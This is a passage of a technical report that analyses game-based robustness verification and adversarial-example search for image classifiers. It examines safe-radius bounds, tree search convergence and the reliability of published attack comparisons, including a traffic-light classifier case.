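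They also define the ends of the interval as the distances their search returns, which may not be the best possible ones. A search that stops early could return five pixels with a cooperator and four with an adversary, which would put the lower end of the interval above the upper end. The distance found with chance as player II is guaranteed to fall inside the interval only if the search has found the best play in all three cases.

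The upper end has another problem in the 2018 version. A keypoint's Gaussian spreads over the whole image, and the formal rules let player II choose any set of dimensions, whichever keypoint player I has named. An adversary can therefore ignore the keypoint and change so many pixels at once that the image leaves the ball on the first turn. The adversary's role is informative only if player I's choice restricts player II, as it does in the four-pixel game, where each feature has its own pixels.

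### One minimisation split in two

When the players cooperate, their goals don't conflict. Wicker and colleagues note that this version of the game isn't zero-sum, meaning one player's gain isn't the other's loss. Choosing the best feature and then the best pixel in it gives the same result as choosing the best pixel in the whole image. The cooperative game is therefore the smallest-change problem from the start of this report, a single minimisation with each step split into two choices.

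Suppose x* is the nearest adversarial example that the players can reach in steps of the permitted size. They can reach it by moving towards it one dimension at a time. No image on the way is farther from the original than x*, so if play stops early, it stops at an adversarial example at least as close. The best cooperative play therefore ends at the smallest distance the players can reach with those steps.

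The split leaves far fewer options for the first choice. *Safety verification for deep neural networks with provable guarantees* (Kwiatkowska, 2019), a talk on this work, gives the example of a photograph of a tree with 4,000 by 2,000 pixels. It has 24 million dimensions, too many to try every combination of values. If SIFT finds 200 keypoints in such a photograph, player I has 200 options. Player I can use the keypoint weights to decide which to try first, and each completed play gives information about a whole feature as well as about individual pixels.

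But the split doesn't remove any images from the search. Player II still has to find the right pixels.

In *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019) applied the same two-step cooperative game to video. They measured the perturbation in the optical flow, the pattern of movement between neighbouring frames. Player I picks one flow from the sequence, and player II picks the dimensions to change in it.

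With chance as player II, only player I makes decisions, so the game becomes a Markov decision process, in which a single decision-maker's actions determine the probabilities of the next state. Krone and colleagues also describe their attack, RIBA, as a Markov decision process, but their state is always the original image, and each episode ends after one complete perturbation. RIBA therefore has no sequence of moves to plan, whereas in the game each change alters the image that the players face next.

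### Giving player I the choice of sides

Wu and colleagues kept the alternating moves but changed the roles and dropped chance as a player. In their version, player II always tries to minimise the distance to an adversarial example. Player I either helps player II or competes by naming features that make the attack harder.

They also replaced the reward with the distance itself, so a smaller value is better for the attack. An adversarial example inside the ball gives a value of at most d, and leaving the ball gives a value greater than d. Player II must stay within the feature that player I chose.

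The two versions of player I correspond to two quantities. With a cooperating player I, the value of the game is the maximum safe radius, the distance from the image to its nearest adversarial example:

MSR(x) = min { ‖x′ − x‖ : x′ is an adversarial example within distance d of x }

If no adversarial example lies within distance d of the original image, Wu and colleagues record the maximum safe radius only as some number greater than d. They call it an absolute safety radius because no image closer than that is adversarial.

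With a competing player I, the value is the feature robustness, the distance that player II needs when an opponent decides which feature is open to change at each turn. For an image z that is not yet adversarial, Wu and colleagues define it recursively:

FR(z) = max over features λ of [ min over changes from z to z′ within λ of ( ‖z′ − z‖ + FR(z′) ) ]

Once z is adversarial, FR(z) is zero. The maximum is player I's choice of feature and the minimum is player II's reply.

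The maximum safe radius cannot exceed the feature robustness. If the competitive game ends at an adversarial example, that example is at least as far from the original image as the nearest one. If the game ends outside the ball, its value is greater than d, while the maximum safe radius is at most d if the ball contains an adversarial example. If the ball contains none, Wu and colleagues give both quantities the same value. The two are also equal when the whole image is a single feature, because player I then has nothing to choose.

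### The four-pixel game with a competing player I

When player I cooperates, play is the same as with the 2018 cooperator, and the maximum safe radius is two pixels. A competing player I names feature A on the first turn. Player II switches on pixel 1, which raises the total to 4, and now needs only one pixel from B. Player I names A again, so player II has to use pixel 2, which raises the total to 5. Feature A has no pixels left, so player I must name B, and the label flips at three pixels.

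Player I can't delay the attack past the third turn. Feature B has only two pixels, so player I must name A by that turn, and player II then switches on pixel 1. Any three pixels that include pixel 1 total at least 7, so the feature robustness is three.

In the 2018 game, the adversarial player II also raised the distance from two to three, and both plays switched on pixels 1, 2 and 3. The extra pixel arose there because player II deliberately chose a bad pixel in a feature that player I needed, whereas here it arose because player I kept player II in a feature with no useful pixels left.

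Dividing the same four pixels into features in other ways shows the difference. The table gives the number of pixels needed under best play.

| Features | Both cooperate | Adversarial player II | Competing player I |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four pixels together | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Pixels 1 and 2; pixels 3 and 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Each pixel separate | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Player II has complete control when there is a single feature, so a hostile player II can leave pixel 1 until last, while player I has complete control when there are four features. The cooperative result never changes, because it depends only on the classifier and the image. Feature robustness also depends on how the image is divided into features, so two networks' values are comparable only if they come from the same partition.

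### Keeping to one feature

Wu and colleagues illustrate their two quantities with a picture whose features are the sky, trees, a cat and grass. The nearest adversarial example changes two pixels, each in a different feature. An attack confined to one feature has to change three pixels in the sky, three in the cat, four in the trees or five in the grass.

The figure of five for the grass comes from a simpler version of feature robustness, in which player I names one feature and player II can change only pixels in that feature. With a budget of four pixels, player I can prevent an adversarial example by naming the grass, and Wu and colleagues call the existence of adversarial examples controllable in this case. With a budget of seven, no choice of feature prevents one.

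In the four-pixel game, the two versions give different results. Switching on all of A gives a total of 5, and switching on all of B gives 4. Neither feature alone can flip the label, so the simpler version returns "greater than d". The other version's value of three depends on the rule that each pixel can change only once, which eventually forces player I to leave A.

Wu and colleagues' definition of the full version is ambiguous. One clause assigns a value greater than d whenever the chosen feature can't produce an adversarial example on its own. Read literally, this gives "greater than d" for the four-pixel game, although the formal game with the once-only rule gives three. Their experiments seem to follow the simpler version, since they take the largest of the features' individual safe radii. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) likewise describes the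 problem as measuring the robustness of individual features.

The recursive definition and the game can also give different distances. The definition adds up the lengths of the steps, while the game uses the distance between the first and last images. A change of 0.3 in one feature followed by 0.4 in another adds up to 0.7, but the L2 distance from the original is 0.5. Under L1 the two distances are equal as long as no step undoes an earlier one, so the proof by Wu and colleagues that they always match is too general.

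A real attacker can change more than the grass, so the maximum safe radius is more relevant to security. Feature robustness is better suited to studying which parts of an image a classification depends on, and Wu and colleagues connect it to research on explaining networks' decisions.

### Similar questions in recent work

Researchers still study both quantities, mostly without the game. *FocusBranch* (2026) tries to prove that no change to at most ε pixels can alter the prediction, or equivalently that the maximum safe radius, counted in pixels, is greater than ε. In the four-pixel game, this can be proved for ε = 1 but not for ε = 2. The method divides the possible perturbations according to how many changed pixels may lie outside a chosen set.

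*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) is closer to the single-feature version of feature robustness. It fixes a set of dimensions, chosen for their influence on a target class, and checks whether changes of up to ε in those dimensions could make the target class score as high as the correct one.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) looks for the set itself, meaning dimensions that can all change by up to ε without affecting the class. The search stops when the verifier, the program that checks robustness, can't confirm that this still holds with any other dimension added. The resulting set may not be the largest. In the four-pixel game, pixels 1 and 2 form such a set, since adding either remaining pixel makes it possible to flip the label, but pixels 2, 3 and 4 form a larger one.

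## How is the game searched, and what does the search guarantee?

When both players cooperate, the best play ends at the nearest adversarial example they can reach. Finding that play requires searching a tree whose root is the original image. Each possible move leads to a child, and a complete play is a path from the root to either an adversarial example or an image outside the ball of radius d.

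The game tree is far too large to search completely. Wicker and colleagues estimate its size as the number of dimensions raised to the power of the longest play. This is roughly 1,000²⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 50,000¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴⁷⁰) for ImageNet. Many plays produce the same image, because 20 changes to different dimensions can be made in any of 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders with the same result. But there are still about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 dimensions out of 1,000.

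Wicker and colleagues sample the game tree with Monte Carlo tree search. Each adversarial example it finds gives an upper bound on the maximum safe radius. Wu and colleagues add two other searches whose lower bounds approach that radius.

### One round of Monte Carlo tree search

The search keeps the part of the tree it has explored so far. In Wu and colleagues' version, each node stores n, the number of plays that have passed through it, and r, the sum of the distances at which those plays ended. Each round of the search has four steps.

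1. *Selection.* Start at the root and move from child to child, favouring children with a short mean distance or few visits, until reaching a node with no children in the partial tree.
2. *Expansion.* Add children to that node. They are features if player I moves next and changes to dimensions if player II does.
3. *Simulation.* Play at random from a new child until the image is adversarial or leaves the ball. In the 2018 experiments, the keypoint weights and Gaussians guided these random moves.
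4. *Backpropagation.* Add the final distance to r and 1 to n at every node on the path back to the root. (This has nothing to do with the backpropagation that computes gradients.)

The selection step gives each child a value

v = d · n / r + √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the parent. The first term is d divided by the child's mean distance, so it is large for children that have led to small perturbations. The second term is large for children with few visits. The search picks a child with probability v divided by the sum of all the children's values.

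Suppose d = 5 and the parent has had 10 visits, shared between two children.

| | First child | Second child |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, n | 4 | 6 |
| Total distance, r | 10 | 24 |
| Mean distance | 2.5 | 4 |
| d divided by the mean distance | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Exploration term | 1.07 | 0.88 |
| Value, v | 3.07 | 2.13 |
| Probability | 0.59 | 0.41 |

If the search picks the first child and the random play ends in an adversarial example at distance 3, that child now has 5 visits and a total distance of 13. Its mean distance rises to 2.6, and its probability in the next round falls to 0.58.

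A round can take many queries, since the attack has to check the label after each change in the random play. The 2018 paper gives two versions of the expansion step, which differ a lot in how many random plays they run. In the main text, the search adds all the children of a node and runs a random play from each. In the appendix, it adds only one child. If player II has 100 pixels to choose from and can make each one black or white, the first version runs 200 random plays and the second runs one.

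After a set time or number of rounds, the 2018 search also commits to a move by making the child with the best mean reward the new root and continuing from there. This focuses the search on a promising part of the tree, but it can permanently discard the best play. If the smallest adversarial example needs pixel 1 and the search has committed to pixel 2, later rounds can't restart from the original image.

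### Does the search converge to the best play?

The selection rule comes from UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), a method for planning and game playing introduced in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006). UCT treats the choice at each node as a bandit problem, in which the player must balance trying uncertain options against repeating good ones. It always takes the child with the highest value. Kocsis and Szepesvári assume rewards between 0 and 1 and scale up the exploration term for deeper trees. They conclude that the probability of choosing the wrong first move falls to zero at a polynomial rate as the number of plays grows.

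Wu and colleagues' rule samples a child instead of taking the best one. If the mean distances in the example stayed at 2.5 and 4, UCT's rule would pick the first child about 45 times in a row before trying the second again. Sampling would pick the second child in roughly 40% of rounds, and this share would never fall to zero. The mean distance at the parent would settle near 3.1, although its best child has a mean of 2.5. The 2006 result relies on weak children receiving a vanishing share of the visits, so it doesn't apply to this rule.

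The 2018 version has a different problem with scale. Its value for a child is the mean reward plus the same exploration term, but the rewards for perturbations of 20 and 21 pixels differ by only about 0.002. Until a child has had about five million visits, the exploration term is larger than that difference, and the search spreads its visits almost evenly between the two. Multiplying the reward by d, as Wu and colleagues do, helps considerably. With d = 20, the difference grows from 0.002 to 0.048.

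The proof of the 2006 result assumes that average rewards settle quickly at every node. *POLY-HOOT*, a later paper on tree search with continuous actions, calls this assumption unrealistic because the choices lower in the tree keep changing, and concludes that the analysis is unlikely to hold in general.

Even when UCT converges, it can take extremely long. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) constructs binary trees of depth D on which UCT's regret, the total reward lost by not playing the best path every time, grows like D − 1 nested exponentials. At depth 4 the expression is e^(e^e), or about 3.8 million, and at depth 5 it has more than a million digits. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (2024) raises the same concern about the search used by the Go program AlphaGo. These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that image classifiers produce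 such trees.

UCT does much better on more ordinary trees. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested it on random game trees with B choices per turn and D turns, and found that it needed on the order of B^(D/2) plays to find the right move, which is the square root of the number of complete plays. For a tree with 10⁶⁰ complete plays, UCT would need on the order of 10³⁰, which would take about 30 trillion years at a billion plays per second.

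Other tree searches have firmer guarantees but also take a long time to run. *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation* (2024) describes an earlier method, AMS, whose error falls in proportion to H ln N / N, where H is the number of turns and N the sample size. Its running time grows as (|A|N)^H, where |A| is the number of possible actions. With 1,000 actions, 20 turns and a sample size of 100, (|A|N)^H is 10¹⁰⁰.

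Wicker and colleagues claim that their search converges once it has expanded the whole tree. This is true of any method that tries every option and keeps the best result.

### What a stopped run proves

In practice, the search stops when it hasn't improved on its best adversarial example for 1/ε rounds, rounded up. Wicker and colleagues call this 1/ε-convergence. They used values such as ε = 0.1 and 0.05, which mean 10 and 20 rounds.

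ε does not limit how far the result can be from the optimum, even though it looks like an error tolerance. If each round has a 1% chance of finding a smaller perturbation, a search that stops after 20 failures in a row has a 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, chance of stopping before it finds one.

The 2018 paper plots the best distance, the current distance and a moving average, and treats it as evidence of convergence when the three come together. For two MNIST digits, the search settled on two-pixel changes in fewer than 50 iterations, and Wicker and colleagues confirmed that these were optimal. Confirming this is feasible for such small changes because ruling out a one-pixel solution takes at most 1,568 queries when each of the 784 pixels can turn black or white. A one-pixel change to a traffic-light image is also optimal, because no adversarial example can change fewer pixels.

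On VGG16, the curves also levelled off within 20 simulations, but the perturbations covered between 113 and 287 pixels. An exhaustive check is impossible at that size, and the flat curves could equally mean that the search had stopped making progress.

As with any attack, a search stopped before it finishes gives only an upper bound on the maximum safe radius, because it may have missed a smaller adversarial example. More search time can only tighten the bound. Wicker and colleagues' claim that a network is safe when the algorithm can't find adversarial examples holds only after a complete search, and even then only for the images the moves can reach.

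### Lower bounds with A* search

A search must rule out every image within a given distance to show that no adversarial example is closer. Wu and colleagues use A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, to do this for the cooperative game.

A* keeps a list of images it has reached but not yet explored. For each, it estimates how far the nearest adversarial example reachable through that image is from the original image. It then explores the image with the lowest estimate. If the estimates are never too high, the algorithm is called admissible, and the first adversarial example it selects for exploration is the nearest one on the search grid. Until then, the lowest estimate on the list is a lower bound on the distance to that nearest example.

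This kind of estimate requires a limit on how quickly the classifier's scores can change. The earlier linear classifier has margin 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃, and its image has a margin of 0.7. Under L1, a change of size s can lower the margin by at most 2s, so an image with margin m is at least m/2 away from the boundary. The starting estimate is therefore 0.7/2 = 0.35. With steps of τ = 0.1, the possible first moves in the helpful directions are as follows.

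| Move | Distance so far | New margin | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the first entry | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.350 |
| Raise the second entry | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.1 + 0.30 = 0.400 |
| Lower the third entry | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.1 + 0.325 = 0.425 |

A* follows the first move and lowers the same entry again. After three steps the margin is 0.1 and the estimate is still 0.35. The fourth step flips the label at a distance of 0.4. No other image on the list has an estimate below 0.4, so 0.4 is the smallest adversarial change that steps of 0.1 can reach. The true minimum is 0.35, which lies between two steps.

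Adding the two parts of the estimate works under L1 but not under L2, where the lengths of successive steps can add up to more than the distance from the original. Under L2, the square root of the sum of squares can serve as an admissible estimate, as long as later moves don't undo earlier ones.

A*'s weakness is that its list grows very long. When every pixel of a 28 by 28 greyscale image can go up or down, one move can produce 1,568 images, two moves more than a million, and three moves more than 600 million. If the score limit is loose, the estimates are barely larger than the distance already travelled, and A* must search nearly all of these images before the lower bound rises.

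### Alpha-beta pruning for the competitive game

When player I competes, the result is a maximum over features of a minimum over changes. A* searches for one short path, but here a short path counts only if player I can't prevent it. Wu and colleagues therefore use alpha-beta pruning, a method from chess programs that skips moves that can't affect the result.

In the four-pixel game, feature A contained pixels 1 and 2, feature B contained pixels 3 and 4, and the label flipped when 4p₁ + p₂ + 2p₃ + 2p₄ reached 6. Suppose the search has found that naming A first leads to a distance of three. It then finds that if player I names B first, player II can reply with pixel 3, which also leads to a distance of three. Player I therefore can't gain anything by starting with B, and the search can skip the reply with pixel 4.

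Pruning leaves the final value unchanged. A pruned search can also give a lower bound on that value before it reaches the end of every play, if it scores each unfinished play with an estimate that is never too high. The maxima and minima computed from those scores then can't be too high either.

Upper bounds are harder to get in the competitive game. One adversarial example is enough to bound the maximum safe radius, but it does not bound feature robustness, because player I might have been able to prevent it by naming another feature. An upper bound on feature robustness requires a successful reply to every choice player I could make. In the simpler version, where player II must stay within a single feature, a tester can search each feature separately and take the largest of the distances found. This is practical with ten features, but if even one search finds nothing, the searches give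 no finite bound.

### From the grid to all images

All these searches change dimensions in steps of τ, so they visit only the images reachable from the original in such steps, called the τ-grid. An adversarial example may lie between grid images. Wu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the classifier is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a fixed number limits how fast each class's score can change with distance.

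The argument starts with rounding. Moving each dimension to its nearest grid value changes it by at most τ/2. For an image with n dimensions, the distance from any image to the nearest grid image under L_k is therefore at most

e = ½ · n^(1/k) · τ

This is nτ/2 under L1, √n · τ/2 under L2 and τ/2 under L∞. The nearest grid image can lie just outside the ball or the valid pixel range, so a careful search must also include grid images just beyond these limits.

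Let L_c be the limit for the correct class and L_i the limit for another class i. Over a distance e, the correct class's score can fall by at most L_c · e and the other's can rise by at most L_i · e. If the correct class's score on a grid image exceeds the score of every other class i by more than (L_c + L_i) · e, the classifier must also be right on all images within e of it.

Now suppose every correctly classified grid image has a gap this large. An adversarial example can't lie within e of any of them, so the grid image nearest to it must be adversarial too. Rounding the nearest adversarial example to the grid thus gives an adversarial grid image at most e farther from the original. Writing G for the distance to the nearest adversarial grid image, this means

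G − e ≤ MSR ≤ G

where MSR is the maximum safe radius. The same correction applies to the A* bound, which is a lower bound on G. To get a lower bound on the distance to any adversarial example, the tester still has to subtract e.

For a 784-dimensional MNIST image and τ = 0.1, the L2 error e is ½ · 28 · 0.1 = 1.4. To reduce the error to 0.1, τ must be about 0.007. The table gives the same calculation for other images.

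| Image | e under L1, τ = 0.1 | e under L2, τ = 0.1 | e under L∞, τ = 0.1 | τ for an L2 error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 by 28, greyscale | 39.2 | 1.4 | 0.05 | 0.0071 |
| 32 by 32, colour | 153.6 | 2.8 | 0.05 | 0.0036 |
| 224 by 224, colour | 7,526 | 19.4 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |

One brightness level in an ordinary image file is 1/255, or about 0.0039. The required τ is slightly below one level for the small colour image and about an eighth of a level for the photograph.

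A grid with τ = 1/255 contains every ordinary 8-bit image of the same size, so a complete search of it would give the exact answer for those files without any Lipschitz limit. Such a search is impractical even for 28 by 28 greyscale images, because the grid contains 256⁷⁸⁴ of them, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸.

### When can the Lipschitz condition hold?

Even a very fine grid fails the condition if the ball contains an adversarial grid image, although the required gap gets smaller as τ shrinks. On any path from the original to that image that changes one dimension by τ at a time, a correctly classified grid image must at some point be followed by a misclassified one, and the distance between them is τ.

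But under the condition, the classifier is right on everything within e of a correctly classified grid image. Under L2, e is at least τ for any image with four or more dimensions, so the classifier should have been right on the next image on the walk too. The same contradiction arises under L1 with two or more dimensions. For real images under these two distances, the condition can therefore hold only when the ball contains no adversarial grid image. The argument above then also rules out adversarial examples between grid images.

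For the linear classifier, the margin can fall by at most 2 per unit of L1 distance. Since e is 1.5τ, the condition requires every correctly classified grid image to have a margin of at least 3τ. But lowering the first entry by τ reduces the margin by 2τ, so the last correctly classified image before the label flips has a margin of at most 2τ. Both bounds are proportional to τ, so the condition fails on every grid, however fine.

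Under L∞, the general contradiction does not arise because e is only τ/2. The condition still fails in this example because it requires a margin of 1.75τ, while a step in the third entry changes the margin by only 0.5τ. Some correctly classified grid images therefore lie much closer to the boundary than the condition allows.

The theorem is thus of little use for measuring how close G is to the true safe radius, at least under L1 and L2, but it can still prove that a smaller ball is safe. If the tester chooses d below the safe radius (0.35 in the linear example), every image in the ball has a positive margin, and a small enough τ will satisfy the condition.

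| Radius to prove safe, L1 | Smallest margin in the ball | Largest τ that works |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.100 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.033 |
| 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.007 |

As the radius approaches the true value, the margin near the edge of the ball goes to zero, so τ does too, and the number of grid images grows rapidly. A tester doesn't know the safe radius in advance and would have to try one value of d after another.

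A linear classifier doesn't need a grid, since dividing the original margin by 2 gives the exact answer. The grid can help on a deep network because the search measures the margin again at each image, so it doesn't have to assume that the scores change at the fastest possible rate all the way from the original to the edge of the ball.

### Gaps in the 2018 theorem, and L0

Wicker and colleagues' 2018 version of this guarantee contains two errors that Wu and colleagues' later version avoids. One is the claim that balls of L1 radius τ/2 around the grid images cover the whole region. This is true in one dimension, but in two, the centre of a grid square is τ/2 from each corner horizontally and τ/2 vertically, so its L1 distance from each corner is τ. For an MNIST image with τ = 0.1, the correct radius is 39.2, but the 2018 proof uses 0.05.

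The other error is in the bound on τ. The 2018 theorem requires τ ≤ 2ℓ/ħ, where ħ is the Lipschitz limit and ℓ is the smallest change in the original class's confidence between any two images with different labels. Two images on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close together, and a continuous network will give them almost the same confidences, so ℓ is zero and no positive τ meets the requirement. Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test images, but these are usually far apart, so the estimate would be much too large. Wu and colleagues instead use the margin at each grid image.

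The 2018 moves can't reach the whole grid on colour images either, because they change all three channels of a pixel together. For example, they generally can't reach an image that differs from the original only by having more red in one pixel, even though that image is on the grid. Wu and colleagues' single-dimension moves remove this problem.

Neither version of the guarantee covers L0, the number of changed dimensions, which the 2018 paper uses for its main comparison. Rounding an image to the grid may alter every dimension by a tiny amount, which is negligible under L∞ but the largest possible change under L0. The experiments also changed pixels only to black or white, skipping the values in between. If turning one pixel mid-grey flips the label but turning it black or white doesn't, the search will miss that one-pixel solution. The distances found in those experiments are valid upper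 bounds on the minimum, but the theorems don't limit how far above it they can be.

### How far apart are the bounds in practice?

For one MNIST digit, Wu and colleagues report a lower bound of 0.012 and an upper bound of 2.84 on the maximum safe radius. The upper bound is more than 230 times the lower one. In L2 distance, 0.012 covers a change of three brightness levels in one pixel, while 2.84 is roughly equivalent to turning eight pixels from black to white.

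Wu and colleagues don't give τ or the Lipschitz limit behind these figures, so a reader can't check that the required condition holds. Under L2, the correction e is 14τ for an MNIST image. If 0.012 is the direct output of A*, subtracting e leaves a positive value for images off the grid only if τ is below about 0.0009.

A loose Lipschitz limit probably explains such a low bound. Wicker and colleagues note that most common network layers are Lipschitz continuous, and multiplying the layers' limits is one way to get a limit for the whole network. If each of ten layers can stretch distances by up to a factor of 3, the product is 59,049, although no real image may come near that rate of change. Tighter limits require a more careful analysis of the parameters. A black-box tester can measure how fast the scores change between the images they submit, but the scores may change faster elsewhere. Proving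 a lower bound therefore requires information from inside the network, although query access is enough to find an upper bound.

Wicker and colleagues report running times only for finding adversarial examples. A traffic-light image took 0.303 seconds on average, including reading and writing the file, and the search found one-pixel solutions within about eight simulations. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they limited the whole search to 20 seconds and each move to 60 seconds. Their pseudo-code checks the overall limit only after a move, so taken literally it would make one move and stop. But the reported perturbations change more than one pixel on average, so the program must return the best image from its random plays rather than the image at the new root.

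## How well did feature-guided search do, and how much was due to the features?

Wicker and colleagues compared feature-guided search with JSMA and the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack, two white-box attacks that also try to change as few entries as possible. They used 1,000 random images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, allowed about a minute per image and counted any wrong class as a success. The table gives the mean L0 distances they reported.

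| | Carlini–Wagner L0 | Feature-guided search | JSMA (softmax outputs) | JSMA (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.5 | 14.1 | 17 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.8 | 9 | 25 | 20 |

They concluded that their attack clearly beats JSMA but not Carlini–Wagner, which would be a good result for a method that can't compute gradients. However, the columns are less comparable than they look.

### Figures from another paper

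Only the feature-guided column comes from new experiments. Wicker and colleagues copied the rest from Carlini and Wagner, who had attacked different images on different networks. Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network has twice as many filters in each convolutional layer as the one in the 2018 paper. Their MNIST network has four convolutional layers, while the main text of the 2018 paper describes one with two. Some networks are easier to fool than others, so the difference in networks alone could explain a gap of a few pixels.

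The copied figures are Carlini and Wagner's averages for the easiest target class, which is the right choice for a comparison with an untargeted attack. (The CIFAR-10 figure in their table is 5.9, not 5.8.)

However, the easiest-target average includes images that the network already misclassified, which need no change. Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network classified 80% of images correctly. If a fifth of the distances were zero, the mean over the other images would be 5.9/0.8, or about 7.4, and JSMA's 20 would become 25. Wicker and colleagues don't say whether they left out misclassified images, so their 9 may need the same correction. On MNIST the correction is negligible because the network was 99.5% accurate.

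The time comparison is also unreliable. Wicker and colleagues (2018) write that JSMA needs several minutes per image and that Carlini–Wagner is ten times slower, which would mean half an hour or more. But Carlini and Wagner report that no attack they ran took longer than a few minutes. Their L0 attack was 2 to 10 times slower than a version of JSMA that they had made 50 times faster. Wicker and colleagues seem to have applied that ratio to JSMA without the speedup.

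Carlini and Wagner declined to publish exact times because running many attacks in parallel had made one of theirs 10 to 100 times faster. Later measurements differ widely, which supports their caution. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020) reports about an hour and a half for nine Carlini–Wagner L0 examples from one CIFAR-10 image, or about ten minutes each. Wu and colleagues measured about 16 seconds per image.

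Wicker and colleagues don't report the number of queries, so we can't tell from their results whether the attack would be practical against a closed model. If a query takes a millisecond on the attacker's own machine, the attacker can make 60,000 in a minute, but that many would be expensive on a paid service.

### Pixels or dimensions?

On CIFAR-10 the ranking also depends on the unit of measurement. According to a footnote in the 2018 paper, the Carlini–Wagner figure is in pixels and the others are in dimensions. Each move in feature-guided search pushes all three channels of a pixel to their highest or lowest value, so nine changed dimensions correspond to about three pixels, or slightly more if some channels were already at the limit. Measured in pixels, feature-guided search would beat Carlini–Wagner, with about 3 changed pixels against 5.9, the reverse of what Wicker and colleagues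 concluded.

But the 5.9 may not be a pixel count, because Carlini and Wagner drop their pixel rule when comparing with attacks that count dimensions, such as JSMA. The table shows the comparison under each reading.

| What the 5.9 counts | Unit of comparison | Carlini–Wagner | Feature-guided search | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | pixels | 5.9 | about 3 | feature-guided search |
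| Pixels | dimensions | 5.9 to 17.7 | 9 | unclear |
| Dimensions | pixels | 2.0 to 5.9 | about 3 | unclear |
| Dimensions | dimensions | 5.9 | 9 | Carlini–Wagner |

In the second row, feature-guided search beats the Carlini–Wagner attack if the latter changes more than 1.5 channels per altered pixel on average. The published figures aren't enough to rank these two attacks. Feature-guided search's lead over JSMA is more certain, because JSMA's 20 dimensions are spread over at least 6.7 pixels. Carlini–Wagner's lead on MNIST is the same whether changes are counted in pixels or channels, because greyscale images have one channel per pixel.

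### A rerun on shared networks

Wu and colleagues avoided most of these problems when they tested their own tool, DeepGame. They ran six attacks themselves on the first 1,000 images of each test set, counted changed pixels for each, left out misclassified images and set a ten-minute limit. SafeCV is the software for the 2018 feature-guided search. L0-TRE is an earlier tool that also ranks dimensions by sensitivity. DLV searches the region around an image layer by layer. Each cell gives the mean number of changed pixels and the mean time per image.

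| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.1 (4.1 s) | 2.9 (5.1 s) |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 7.1 (17.1 s) | 3.5 (15.6 s) |
| L0-TRE | 10.9 (0.2 s) | 2.6 (0.3 s) |
| DLV | 13.0 (181 s) | 3.5 (158 s) |
| SafeCV | 28.0 (12.4 s) | 9.2 (26.3 s) |
| JSMA | 33.9 (3.2 s) | 19.6 (0.8 s) |

Feature-guided search ranked fifth of six on both datasets. It changed four times as many pixels as Carlini–Wagner on MNIST and 2.6 times as many on CIFAR-10. These results clearly place Carlini–Wagner ahead of feature-guided search, a ranking the 2018 figures had not settled.

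Feature-guided search kept a similar advantage over JSMA in the rerun. In the 2018 table, it changed 17% fewer entries than the better version of JSMA on MNIST and 55% fewer on CIFAR-10. In the rerun, it changed 17% and 53% fewer. But JSMA was now four times as fast on MNIST and more than 30 times as fast on CIFAR-10.

The CIFAR-10 mean of 9.2 pixels is very close to the 9 that Wicker and colleagues reported, supposedly in dimensions. Their 2018 figure may have been a pixel count too, but this is only a guess, since the MNIST mean doubled between the two papers and the networks may have differed.

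The rerun's results table contains no success rates or query counts, so an attack that gave up on difficult images could look better than it was. Some of the researchers had also worked on several of the tools, including DLV and SafeCV. They stood to benefit from DeepGame coming first, though they had little reason to want SafeCV to come fifth.

The version of DeepGame that placed first on MNIST used neither SIFT keypoints nor Monte Carlo tree search, so its result is little evidence about either. It grouped dimensions by how sensitive the target's output was to them, then searched with a version of A* that multiplies the estimated remaining distance by a constant. In the linear example, the three possible first moves had estimated totals of 0.350, 0.400 and 0.425. If the attack multiplies the remaining distance by four, the totals become 1.1, 1.3 and 1.4. The gap between the best move and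 the next best grows from 0.05 to 0.2, so the search heads for the decision boundary instead of checking every short path. The search can no longer prove a lower bound, which an attacker doesn't need.

L0-TRE, which uses the same kind of ranking, changed slightly fewer pixels than DeepGame on CIFAR-10 and took about a twentieth of the time. Both tools did much better than the one guided by SIFT. This fits the idea that weights measured on the target are more useful than weights taken from the image, but the tools also use different search methods, which may explain the difference instead.

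### Traffic lights

Wicker and colleagues also attacked a network that had won a competition to classify dashboard photographs as showing a red light, a green light or no light. The network was about 90% accurate. On 1,000 images of 112 by 112 pixels, the search changed an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 dimensions, equivalent to one or two pixels, and took 0.303 seconds per image. In one example, changing one pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence.

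In a targeted test, the attack aimed to make the network classify images as "green". It succeeded on all of the roughly 500 images that were not already in that class, with a mean L0 distance of 3.23 and a mean time of 0.21 seconds. The mean distance is lower than in the untargeted test, even though targeted attacks are normally harder. However, the two tests used different sets of images, and those already classified as green may have been harder to move to another class.

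These results show an alarming weakness in the network, but they're difficult to credit to the attack. There are 25,088 ways to turn one pixel of such an image black or white. If one in ten of them changes the label, random picks would succeed after ten tries on average. If only one in a thousand does, finding one in a fraction of a second could reasonably be credited to the keypoints. Trying all 25,088 on a few dozen images would have shown how many change the label.

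Wicker and colleagues describe the danger to a car as somewhat artificial, because a real controller would also use other sensors. The targeted set probably also included photographs without a traffic light, and labelling one of those "green" is a different kind of mistake from labelling a red light "green".

### Larger photographs and a printed picture

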